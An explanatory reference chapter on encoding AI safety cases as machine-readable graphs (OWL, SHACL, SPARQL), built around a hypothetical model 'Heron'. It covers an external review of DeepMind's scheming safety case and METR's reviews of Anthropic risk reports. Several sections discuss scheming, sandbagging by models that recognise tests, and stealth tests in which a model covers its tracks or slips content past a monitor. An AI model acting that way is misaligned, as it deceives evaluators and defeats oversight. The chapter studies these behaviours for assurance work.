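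OntoGSN also does not check the text of any goal. Every rule would work as before if the statement of G1 were "Heron is nice". RISKMAN has a similar limit. It is an ontology with SHACL shapes for the risk files that medical-device manufacturers submit to certification bodies (Diller, 2026). It can check how a manufacturer documents a safeguard, but its designers did not intend it to determine whether the safeguard is technically adequate.

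### Evidence that tools write themselves

Someone entering Heron's case by hand has to type in each solution. The US defence research agency, DARPA, set up a programme called ARCOS that tried to get software to produce the evidence instead. The programme was meant to let certifiers decide quickly whether the risk from a piece of software is acceptable. It divided the work into generating evidence, curating it, and building the safety case.

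*DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) describes a project by SRI International, Honeywell and the University of Washington on the first of these tasks. The project's test case was a small drone's safety module, which detects and responds to certain failures. The module's requirements cover events such as a low battery or a lost GPS signal.

The engineers wrote each requirement in a restricted form of English with a precise meaning. One program read the requirements and generated tests with the correct result for each. Another, called a model checker, searched a model of the requirements for cases where a stated property would fail. Other tools checked the code for certain kinds of error. The project labelled data by what it represents in the world, so software could detect when a programmer used air speed where the design called for ground speed.

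A workflow program ran the tools, tracked how the evidence changed as the design did, and sent the results to RACK, a knowledge base for certification evidence. Shankar and colleagues wrote an ontology for this, based on a W3C vocabulary for provenance. It records which requirements a set of tests came from and which tool produced the tests. If an engineer later finds a bug in the test generator, a query can list all the evidence the bug might affect.

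DesCert automated producing and filing evidence, but not judging whether the evidence is enough. Shankar and colleagues say that a good safety case makes it easy for a sceptical reviewer to find its flaws. They list many possible sources of hidden flaws, including missing requirements, unjustified assumptions and untrustworthy tools.

Heron's developer could copy the drone project's filing system more easily than its tests. A program can use the drone's requirements to work out the correct response to a low battery in advance, but Heron has no list of requirements from which a program could derive a complete test for dangerous skill.

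### Labels for claims, arguments and evidence

OntoGSN has one class for all goals. A regulator comparing several developers would want to distinguish, for instance, a claim that a model lacks a dangerous skill from the weaker claim that a filter blocks it. Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, offer labels for such distinctions.

They sort claims into three types. An assertion-based claim is that the system is safe, either outright or compared with another system. A constrained claim is that it is safe within stated limits, such as text-only use by authorised staff. A capability-limited claim is that it is safe because of something it cannot or will not do. This last type has two branches. The claim is intrinsic to the model if Heron refuses to plan an attack because of its training, and control-based if a separate filter stops the request.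 The difference matters if somebody steals the weights, because the thief gets the model without the filter.

Arguments come in six types, each with its usual kinds of reasoning:

| Argument type | How it might run for Heron | Usual reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrative | The filter, the monitoring and the human review each meet their own standard | Deduction |
| Comparative | Heron is no more dangerous than the model it replaces | Generalising from tests, statistics or analogy |
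| Risk-based | The estimated risk is below the company's limit | Statistics, or deduction from a framework |
| Causal | Engineers found out why an earlier version failed and removed the cause | Inference to the best explanation |
| Capability-oriented | Heron has no internet access, so it cannot send data out | Deduction |
| Normative | The company followed a recognised standard | Deduction, sometimes statistics |

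The last column shows where OWL could help, because an OWL reasoner performs deduction. Given the statement that Heron has no internet access and a rule that systems without internet access cannot send data out, the reasoner can derive that Heron cannot send data out. But it cannot determine how many failed break-ins justify a general conclusion, or which explanation of an old failure is best.

The seven families of evidence are tests, comparisons, expert judgement, risk models, mathematical proofs, records from real use, and studies of the model's internal workings.

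Because Lee and colleagues let their categories overlap, some types appear twice. An argument that a company followed a safety framework counts as both risk-based and normative. Mathematical proof is a family of evidence and also appears under the study of internal workings. The list of claim types also varies. One passage names four groups, including a "threshold-based" group that has no heading.

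RDF has no trouble with an item that belongs to two classes. The developer can enter both:

```
ex:Argument5  a  ex:RiskBasedArgument , ex:NormativeArgument .
```

Overlapping categories cause problems when someone counts or compares arguments. Suppose two companies make the same argument from a framework, but one labels it risk-based and the other labels it normative. A regulator who searches for risk-based arguments finds only the first. A SHACL rule requiring exactly one label would not help, because it would reject a company that correctly entered both. A better remedy is to give arguments from a framework their own class and make it a subclass of both the risk-based and normative classes. A reasoner can then find these arguments under either heading. This works only for overlaps that the designers know about in advance.

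The labels are probably most useful for deciding which fields a record needs. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies on safety cases, mostly for AI, and found the same omissions again and again. Many cases claimed that a system was no worse than some baseline without saying whether anybody had ever shown the baseline to be safe. Many did not say how recent or independent their evidence was. At most a tenth of the studies linked claims to monitoring after release. A short shape can catch part of the first omission:

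```
ex:ComparisonShape  a  sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetClass  ex:ComparativeArgument ;
    sh:property [
        sh:path      ex:baseline ;
        sh:minCount  1 ] .
```

Any comparative argument without a named baseline now breaks a rule. A second shape could require the baseline to have its own safety case, or a statement that it has none.

Lee and colleagues propose three linked tools for using such records. A builder would help developers turn risk assessments and test results into a safety case, and update the case after each new test. A validator would then examine the case. A registry would store the approved versions so that oversight bodies could compare systems and trace changes. The registry depends most on shared labels because comparing systems from different companies requires them, while a builder can follow one company's own conventions.

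### Can software learn what a good argument looks like?

People wrote the rules in OntoGSN one at a time. In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) instead trained graph neural networks on existing safety cases and related arguments. These networks process the text of each item together with the items linked to it.

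The researchers collected 46 cases written by people and 217 written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Of the human-written cases, 39 concern drones. The GPT-4o cases had no links, so the researchers asked GPT-4o to add them.

In the first task, the software received two items from a case and estimated whether a link should join them. The score is the chance that the software ranks a real link above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best network, trained on human cases, scored 0.855 on new human cases according to the results table, though the abstract gives about 0.76. Language models given only the text of the two items and a few examples scored between 0.51 and 0.59. When the researchers removed the part of the best network that processes links, its score fell to 0.677, so the surrounding structure evidently contains information that the wording does not.

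Training on GPT-4o's cases alone gave a best score of only 0.667 on human cases. Training on both GPT-4o's and human cases gave a best score of 0.868, hardly better than training on human cases alone. GPT-4o seems to link its arguments differently from people. When the researchers matched its items to those in human versions of the same cases, agreement between the links averaged only 0.18 and 0.50 out of 1 for the two collections.

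A tool of this kind could suggest links that Heron's developer forgot, or flag unusual ones for a reviewer. But it learns which links people tend to draw. If most authors connect a failed practice attack directly to a claim about real networks, the software will learn to accept that step. Ikhwantri and Marijan present the networks as a way to study structure, and warn that a good score does not make an argument logically sound.

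The second task was to tell whether a person or GPT-4o had written a case. The two best networks were right 97% of the time, with two mistakes in 72 test cases. A program that always answered "GPT-4o" would have been right 85% of the time, because GPT-4o wrote 61 of the 72 cases, so the 97% is less impressive than it sounds. The same program would score about 0.92 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms. The two networks scored 0.984 in the results table, while the abstract reports about 0.94.

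The networks may also have learned something other than authorship. People wrote all the drone cases, which use a simple tree layout, while all the GPT-4o cases use GSN. A network that recognised drones, or trees, would get most of the answers right. Ikhwantri and Marijan add that the networks might be detecting traces of the prompt used to generate GPT-4o's links. A regulator who wants to know whether a language model drafted Heron's safety case would do better to require the developer to record it.

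## Qualitative evidence: what one external review found

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that addresses scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) assessed it almost a year later. Most of the review's objections concern what words mean, whether premises are supported and whether tests are relevant, so they show how far a machine-readable record could have helped.

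### The case and its reviewers

DeepMind's argument has two branches. The first is that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. These are stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, the ability to work out and use the details of its own situation. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. An OWL reasoner could confirm that, given these premises, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm if misaligned, so any fault must lie in the premises or in what the terms mean.

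DeepMind uses published literature and its own threat modelling (working out how harm could come about) to support the branch about what a model would need. It supports the branch about Gemini with eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives results for a preview version of the model. In 50 trials, the preview version never succeeded on eight of the eleven awareness tests. Its best result was 42%, on a test that required it to change a configuration to give itself access to more tools. It had low success rates on three of the five stealth tests.

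Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Some had never worked on a safety case before. They had little contact with the developer, unlike METR in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

The reviewers set out to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not safe to deploy, to counter the bias of people assessing their own product. They judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. Some of their criticism is harsh if the case was only a research exercise. They praised the case as unusually explicit about its argument and its weaknesses. They conclude that it does not rule out severe harm from the model, but they do not claim to have shown that the model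 would cause such harm.

### The Assurance 2.0 method

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a stricter version of CAE that Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed for critical systems in general. Bloomfield is also an author of the review, so its favourable verdict on the method is not independent.

In many safety cases, the smaller claims only suggest that the larger one is true. Under Assurance 2.0, the author should make each step deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be too. This usually requires an extra statement, called a side-claim. Suppose Heron's developer shows that Heron cannot help with phishing, password theft or malware, and concludes that it cannot help with cyberattacks. The conclusion follows only with the side-claim that there are no other kinds of cyberattack. Once the developer writes that down, a critic can see that it is false.

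The author then looks for objections and either answers each one or openly accepts the doubt that remains. The work is finished when nobody can find a credible doubt that would change the decision.

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) distinguish between valid and sound arguments. An argument is valid if its parts connect, it has a single main claim, and every branch ends in evidence or a stated assumption. Their software checks validity, and SHACL shapes and SPARQL queries could do much the same. A valid argument is sound if its premises are also true. People have to judge that, because the software does not interpret the text of the claims.

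The method also separates what a piece of evidence measures from what the author wants to conclude. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with an example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. Abraham Wald advised armouring the engine, even though it had fewer holes, because the data came only from planes that had survived. The lower count suggested that planes hit heavily in the engine had not come back.

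### What a required field could have exposed

The reviewers did not sort their findings by whether software could have caught them. The sorting in this table is this reference's own.

| Finding | Could a schema have caught it? |
|---|---|
| The case does not make its purpose clear | Yes, with a required field |
| It does not say whether the system includes tools and memory | Yes, with a required list of components |
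| It does not define "severe harm" | Yes, if the field requires a measurable limit |
| Its validity period has no measurable end condition | Yes, if the field requires one |
| Evidence connects to claims with no argument in between | Yes, with a required link to an argument |
| Objections remain open and nobody justifies accepting the risk | Yes, with a required answer or justification |
| The main claim is broader than the argument for it | Partly, if both must state their scope |
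| Most awareness tests repeat one task | Partly, if each test names the ability it measures |
| The premise about human oversight has little support | No |
| The tests may not measure awareness | No |

With no stated purpose, the reviewers looked for one in DeepMind's safety framework and the Gemini model card, then listed fourteen possibilities, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation. A purpose field with a few permitted values, such as "deployment decision" and "research", would have settled the question before the review began.

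The missing system description was more serious. DeepMind's case covers "internal deployment", but Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues could not tell whether this meant DeepMind alone or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether "the model" included the software around it. They had to write their own description, with eleven components such as memory, tool access and safety monitors. By their account, DeepMind's tests covered only one of the eleven, the language model itself.

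A required field for "severe harm" might not have been enough. In another paper, DeepMind described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. That description would satisfy a field that accepts any text, but two reviewers could disagree about whether a particular accident qualifies. The review team adopted its own thresholds of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. A schema could require such thresholds, with a number and a unit for each.

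The validity period has a similar problem. DeepMind's case covers immediate successors to the model within four months. A date field could record that period, but DeepMind could add memory or new tools to the model in the second month. The reviewers wanted the case to state which changes would end its validity. This is particularly important because situational awareness and planning make a model more useful, so DeepMind is working to increase the same abilities it claims the model lacks.

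The reviewers list 20 objections to the argument and note that DeepMind had already raised ten of them. DeepMind considered its own objections important but expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers found no estimate of the remaining risk and no explanation of why it was acceptable. A shape could require every objection to link to an answer or to a justified decision to accept the risk. Checking the case against that shape would have immediately listed DeepMind's ten objections, but it could not have found the ten that the reviewers added.

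The wording of the main claim is harder to check. In DeepMind's diagram, the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the text covers only harm through scheming, and the abstract uses the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable". If the diagram and text both drew on one record with separate fields for the kind of harm and the degree of certainty, they could not differ in this way, though somebody would still have to choose the right scope.

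Checks like these could save expert reviewers time. Members of the team spotted many of the gaps on their first reading, and the reviewers say that with closer contact they could have quickly rejected the case and asked for the missing information. Instead, they spent part of their four person-months reconstructing that information. With a validator, they could have sent the case back on the first day and had more time for the questions that need experts.

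### Premises with little support

DeepMind argues that humans under normal company oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. Its diagram labels the evidence for the premise about humans "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company.

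If DeepMind had been required to link to a threat model document, somebody might have noticed that there was none to link to. But DeepMind could have met the requirement by linking to the paragraph itself.

The reviewers offer two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

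The CrowdStrike case is the stronger counterexample, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion limit. Both incidents were accidents, so they count more clearly against the diagram's broad claim than against the narrower one about scheming. Still, they show that a single change approved through normal channels can do enormous damage. A scheming model might need only enough stealth to get one bad change past a busy reviewer.

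DeepMind cites two works as expert consensus for its premise that severe harm requires situational awareness. According to Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, one of the two also describes alignment failures that require no situational awareness. They add that the people or software around a model might give it the information it lacks, for example in its instructions. An RDF record would represent the citation as a link from the cited work to the claim, and the link would look the same whether the work supported all of the claim or only part of it.

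### Tests that may measure something else

Nine of the eleven awareness tests are variations on one task, in which the model must realise it cannot finish its work without changing a configuration file. The reviewers count about three distinct tests in the whole set. If the developer had to label each test with the ability it measures, a query could count the distinct abilities. But the developer would choose the labels, and could label similar tests differently.

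A larger problem is that DeepMind draws conclusions about what the model knows from tests of what it does. A model might fail because it gives up easily or uses tools poorly. It might also understand its situation but deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging. DeepMind acknowledges this possibility, but the reviewers found no measures to rule it out. Most of the tests also last a single session, so they would miss awareness that builds up in a model's memory over weeks.

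Running more trials does not help with this. If a model fails a test 50 times out of 50, its true success rate on that test is probably below 6%. That estimate is fairly precise, but it applies only to that test under those conditions.

The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests gave much support to DeepMind's claim. In one, the model has to cover its tracks, and in the other it has to phrase forbidden content so that a monitor misses it. They counted two others as weak evidence against it. In one of those, a test of sabotaging decisions, current models swayed people 35% to 56% of the time without detection. A developer could enter all five in a graph with the property `ex:supports`, and a count of supporting tests would return five.

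### Likelihood ratios

Assurance 2.0 offers a way to weigh such evidence using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Alan Turing and I. J. Good used the logarithm of this ratio in codebreaking during the Second World War.

Heron's failure in all forty attempts to break into the practice networks is offered as evidence that it lacks the skill to do so. If it does lack the skill, the probability of forty failures is perhaps 0.9. Two reviewers disagree about the probability of forty failures if it has the skill. One thinks a skilled model would almost certainly have succeeded at least once, and puts the probability at 0.1. The other thinks a skilled model could easily have recognised the test and held back, and puts it at 0.6.

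| | Confident reviewer | Sceptical reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the failures if Heron lacks the skill | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability of the failures if Heron has the skill | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Likelihood ratio | 9 | 1.5 |
| Belief in the claim, starting from even odds | 90% | 60% |

The last row comes from multiplying the odds by the ratio. With even odds of 1 to 1, a ratio of 9 gives odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, and a ratio of 1.5 gives odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%. The two reviewers accept the same test report but reach very different conclusions, and a graph that contains only the report cannot show why.

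A likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence, not the probability that the claim is true. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) gives the example of a disease that 1% of people have. A test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 10, which is fairly strong, but someone who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of having the disease because the disease is so rare.

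Independent pieces of evidence can be combined by multiplying their likelihood ratios, which makes double counting dangerous. If Heron's test report is entered twice under different names, a program that treats the entries as independent will multiply 9 by 9 and use a ratio of 81. That raises a probability of 50% to almost 99%, even though the second entry adds no new evidence.

The same thing can happen with tests that are merely similar. As an illustration, if each of DeepMind's eleven awareness tests had a ratio of 1.5, together they would raise a 50% probability to about 99% if all were independent, but only to about 77% if they amounted to three independent tests.

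According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given only the first, but expected if the claim is true. After nine failures on configuration tasks, a tenth is unsurprising and adds little. Evidence of a different type, such as a study of the model's internal workings, could add more.

### Grades in words

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues used the reasoning behind likelihood ratios but reported no numbers in their main findings. They considered the necessary probabilities highly subjective, and the tests overlapped too much to count as independent. Better calculations would also not resolve the main disputes, which were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would hold in real use.

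They chose five verbal grades instead: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. The grades describe how strongly the evidence bears on a claim, not the probability that the claim is true.

| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
| Gemini performs worse than humans on them | Moderate |
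| Gemini lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic awareness | Weak |
| Gemini fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| Gemini lacks sufficient awareness | Weak |

In both groups of tests, the evidence supports the claim about test performance better than the conclusion about the model's abilities. The safety case depends on the conclusions. A single grade for each group would have hidden this difference, so a record should attach a grade to each claim.

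Two members of the team did this weighing. They valued the process because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but they did not find the outputs directly useful, and they recommend the weighing only if time permits. The outputs were probably less useful because DeepMind cannot work out what to fix from a grade of "weak", as it can from the finding that nine tests repeat one task.

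An earlier attempt to quantify confidence had a similar outcome. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to a small, seven-component part of a safety case about cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the overall claim, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, because the small doubts add up. They thought such confidence would be very hard to justify, but they too found that trying to estimate it could improve the case. The same researcher led both projects, so the two findings are not fully independent.

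Many practitioners also doubt quantitative methods. Of 19 interviewed about how they gain confidence in safety cases, 13 viewed such methods negatively and one positively, according to Barrett, Fox and colleagues. An older study by Graydon and Holloway examined twelve of these methods and found that all could give implausible results.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, present a newer method that they say avoids those failures, partly by allowing for claims that depend on each other. For example, if two claims are each 90% likely, the chance that both are true is 81% if they are independent, but can be anywhere from 80% to 90% if they are not. They still test arguments mainly through logic and active challenge, and use the numbers mainly to compare costs with confidence and to find weak parts of an argument.

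### Recording a grade without overstating it

There is still a good case for putting grades in the record. An auditor could list every main claim that relies on weak evidence, or check whether a grade improved after the developer added new tests. To be useful, each grade needs its own identifier and a reason:

```
ex:Grade1  a  ex:EvidenceGrade ;
    ex:ofClaim      ex:NoAwarenessClaim ;
    ex:onEvidence   ex:AwarenessTests ;
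    ex:grade        ex:WeakConfirmation ;
    ex:alternative  "The model was aware but did not act." ;
    ex:reason       "Nine of the eleven tests repeat one task." ;
    ex:gradedBy     ex:Reviewer2 .
```

The field `ex:alternative` records the other explanation that the reviewer considered. A shape can require this field, which would at least remind reviewers to consider an alternative, but it cannot check whether they chose the most plausible one. The software for Assurance 2.0 puts more emphasis on reasons by having users attach an objection to any step they doubt, instead of marking each step as sound. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer this because an objection can include its own claims and supporting argument.

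Converting the grades into numbers can cause problems. SPARQL cannot sort words like "weak" and "moderate" by strength on its own, so a developer might number the five grades from 1 to 5. A dashboard could then average the numbers. One item of strong confirmation (5) and one of disconfirmation (1) would average 3, which means "weak confirmation". That average would hide the disconfirming item, which might be a transcript of the model doing what the developer says it cannot do.

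Converting words to probabilities can be just as misleading. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest 0.9 and 0.99 as representative values for "confident" and "very confident". If an argument needs seven independent claims to be true, rating each claim "confident" gives the argument a probability of about 48%, while rating each "very confident" gives about 93%. Few people choose between those two phrases carefully enough to justify that gap.

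Another option is to count objections. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure of how many known objections the developer has resolved, such as "nine out of ten". A query could easily produce this count, and nobody would have to estimate a probability. But the measure does not define how much confidence each resolved objection adds, and the one left unresolved could be as serious as Heron having recognised every test. A developer could also improve the score by adding easy objections and resolving them.

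Software can make a subjective number look more solid than it is. Barrett, Fox and colleagues asked 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to play experts and estimate the chance that various objections to a cyber safety case would hold. For the objection that cyber risks may outpace monitoring, the panel's estimate was 71%, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points over ten runs. The small spread shows that the procedure gives similar answers when repeated, but 71% could still be wrong because all 50 "experts" are the same model and share its blind spots. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel's estimates were better calibrated than those of a human forecasting site, but those questions had known answers.

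In RDF, the 0.71 from that panel would be a decimal number, just like Heron's score of 0.24, which anyone can recalculate from 12 correct answers out of 50. A program could multiply the two without raising an error. The developer can reduce this risk by using separate properties for measured and judged values, and by requiring every judged value to be linked to the person or model that made the estimate.

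## When developers and auditors disagree

Heron's developer and its auditor may grade the same evidence differently. If the record allows only one grade per claim, someone has to choose whose to enter, and later readers won't see the disagreement. In 2026 the testing organisation METR reviewed several risk reports from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In at least three of these reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about the risk but disputed part of the argument for it.

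### Shared conclusions, disputed reasons

In February, Anthropic reported on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would help cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions, meaning harmful actions that its developer did not intend. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, that is, how likely the assessment was to detect misaligned behaviour if it was present. METR thought the model's awareness of the tests might have weakened the results. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

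As with Heron's forty failures, a clean result is weaker evidence if the assessment could easily have missed the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model had a 10% chance of a hidden fault before the assessment. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1% if the assessment catches nine in ten such faults, but only to about 5% if it catches half.

METR thought several of the report's smaller claims needed more analysis and experiments to support them. It was also more confident in its conclusion because of evidence from outside the tests, since Opus 4.6 had been publicly available for weeks without a major incident by the time of the review.

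Another METR review covered the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about models automating research and development. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but later evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

Much of the criticism concerned an internal survey about how people at Anthropic used the model. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. A record with a separate value for "no answer" would have made this mistake easier to spot, which is also why Heron's record should not show a missing score as zero. The separate value would not have resolved METR's other objections.

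METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the equivalent part of the August report. METR, which had a private version of the report and extensive non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to trigger before the danger becomes serious.

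| Subject of the Anthropic report | METR agreed that | METR disputed or doubted |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned actions by Opus 4.6, February | Risk was very low but not negligible | The sensitivity of the alignment assessment and the strength of several smaller claims |
| Automated research, February | Risk was very low | Whether the report's evidence showed this |
| Automated research, August | Risk was low | Whether the models were still below the early warning threshold |

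If a regulator's database had a single field for "Does the auditor agree?", the answer could be "yes" in all three rows. The field would omit the disputes, which are the most useful part of the reviews for anyone deciding what Anthropic should test next.

### Linking an objection to its target

Anthropic's report on misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 has two versions, dated February 11 and March 3, and METR reviewed both. METR recommends its review of the February version because it covers the report as METR originally received it. If a record linked METR's objections only to "the report", a reader of the March version could not tell which objections still applied.

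Each version of a claim therefore needs its own IRI, and each objection should link to the version that the critic read:

```
ex:Objection1  a  ex:Objection ;
    ex:disputes  ex:AssessmentClaim-Feb11 ;
    ex:raisedBy  ex:METR ;
    ex:reason    "Awareness of the tests may weaken the results." .

ex:AssessmentClaim-Mar3  ex:revises  ex:AssessmentClaim-Feb11 .
```

With these links, a query can list every objection to a claim that the developer has since revised. A person then has to decide whether the revision answers the objection, because software can't determine that by comparing the two texts. METR expected Anthropic's public report to match the March version in content, though perhaps not in exact wording, so a program that compared the files might find many changes, none of which affected the argument.

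An objection also has to name the claim it disputes. "Several subclaims are weak" is clear enough in a summary, but in a graph somebody has to link the criticism to each weak claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August edition, makes this easier because its chapter on misalignment has eight numbered main claims, some with numbered subclaims. Claim 3 is that unknown severe misalignment of a "pervasive" kind, as opposed to a kind that depends on context, is very unlikely. It has four subclaims:

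| Subclaim | Source of the evidence | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| 3.2 | Training processes that Anthropic designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| 3.3 | The training of these particular models | Somewhat unlikely |
| 3.4 | The alignment assessment | Unlikely |

None of the subclaims is as strong as "very unlikely", but several independent reasons to think something unlikely can together make it very unlikely. An auditor could accept all four subclaims and still doubt that they are independent enough to justify "very". That objection is to the step from the subclaims to Claim 3, so the record needs an IRI for that step too. A critic who thinks the models recognised the tests would instead object to subclaim 3.4, which would leave the other three unaffected.

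### A graph for each party

Suppose Heron's developer states that the model made its full effort in cyber trial 7, and the auditor states that it did not. A named graph for each party keeps the two statements apart. TriG, an extension of Turtle, puts the contents of each graph in curly brackets:

```
ex:DeveloperGraph {
    ex:CyberTrial7  ex:fullEffort  true .
}

ex:AuditorGraph {
    ex:CyberTrial7  ex:fullEffort  false .
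}

ex:DeveloperGraph  ex:assertedBy  ex:HeronDeveloper ;
    ex:date  "2026-05-04"^^xsd:date .

ex:AuditorGraph  ex:assertedBy  ex:Auditor ;
    ex:date  "2026-05-20"^^xsd:date .
```

The last four lines are outside the brackets and describe the graphs themselves. Whoever runs the shared database should write them, so that the developer can't attribute its own graph to the auditor.

A SPARQL query can then ask who said what:

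```
SELECT ?party ?answer
WHERE {
  ?graph  ex:assertedBy  ?party .
  GRAPH ?graph { ex:CyberTrial7  ex:fullEffort  ?answer }
}
```

The result has two rows, "true" from the developer and "false" from the auditor.

If the ontology allows each trial only one value for `ex:fullEffort`, merging the graphs produces a contradiction. In the logic behind OWL, every statement follows from a contradiction, so a reasoner could in principle derive any claim about Heron, true or false. In practice, most reasoners stop and report the inconsistency, so the auditor gets no conclusions about any other trial until somebody deletes one of the conflicting statements or separates the graphs again.

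If the ontology has no such limit, the merged graph contains both values without a contradiction. A query for trials in which Heron made its full effort then returns cyber trial 7, and nothing in the result shows that the auditor disagrees.

The outcome can be worse if the disputed value is an IRI, because a reasoner may treat two ratings as one, as it did with two versions of Heron. Suppose the ontology allows only one risk rating per model, and the developer rates Heron `ex:Low` while the auditor rates it `ex:Moderate`. Unless someone has declared the two ratings different, the reasoner will infer that every other model rated `ex:Low` is also rated `ex:Moderate`.

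Keeping the graphs separate doesn't settle who is right. The company still has to decide whether to release the model, so somebody has to choose which graphs the release query uses. A cautious rule would count a statement only if it appears in both parties' graphs. The auditor could then block a release by saying nothing, so the company would also need a deadline for the auditor's answer and a rule for what happens if the auditor misses it.

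### Who wrote a statement, and when

A single `ex:assertedBy` property may be too simple for real reviews. In November, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer Anthropic model. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The summary states METR's views, but a reader may want to know that the developer could change the wording. Separate properties would record who drafted the text, who had a right to edit it, and who approved it.

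The terms of review differ even between reviews by the same organisation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal report, and the three METR researchers describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto it. The researchers report making minor changes after feedback from Anthropic, without altering any conclusion. METR's reviewers had much deeper access when they reviewed the automation section. If neither group objected to a claim, the lack of objection from the better-informed group would be stronger evidence that the claim is sound. A record should therefore state what each reviewer could see.

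The record also needs separate dates for observation and publication. METR published the Mythos 5.2 summary on November 9, but its observations date from September 23. On November 5, METR had published an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That assessment drew on much more internal information, and METR refers readers to it for its broader understanding. A program that sorted METR's statements by publication date would pick the November 9 summary as the latest view, although its observations are older.

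The two documents also use different names for the snapshot METR tested. The summary calls it Claude Mythos 5.2, while the independent assessment calls it "Model 3 Early". A search of the assessment for "Mythos 5.2" could miss the relevant results. Declaring the two names identical would be risky, because "Mythos 5.2" also names the finished product and METR tested a pre-release snapshot. It would be safer to give the snapshot its own IRI, label it "Model 3 Early", and link it to the product as an earlier version.

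### Matching terms from different developers

A regulator who wants to compare companies also has to match their terms. OWL has a property for declaring that two classes always have the same members, but people can easily misuse it for thresholds that only sound alike.

Heron's developer requires extra safeguards if a model solves at least 30% of its laboratory tasks with one attempt at each. Suppose the developer of a rival model, Kestrel, uses the same tasks and 30% threshold but allows ten attempts at each task.

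| Model | Tasks solved with one attempt | Tasks solved with ten attempts | Over its own developer's limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 24% | 38% | No |
| Kestrel | 20% | 35% | Yes |

A regulator's staff see "30% of laboratory tasks" in both policies and declare the two limits equivalent:

```
ex:OverLabLimit  owl:equivalentClass  rival:OverLabLimit .
```

The reasoner infers that Kestrel is over both limits, although Kestrel solved only 20% of the tasks when scored by the rule that Heron's developer uses. It does not infer that Heron is over either limit. The regulator's list of models that need safeguards therefore includes Kestrel and omits Heron, even though Heron did better on both measures. The rule for matching the terms caused the whole error, since all the scores in the data are correct.

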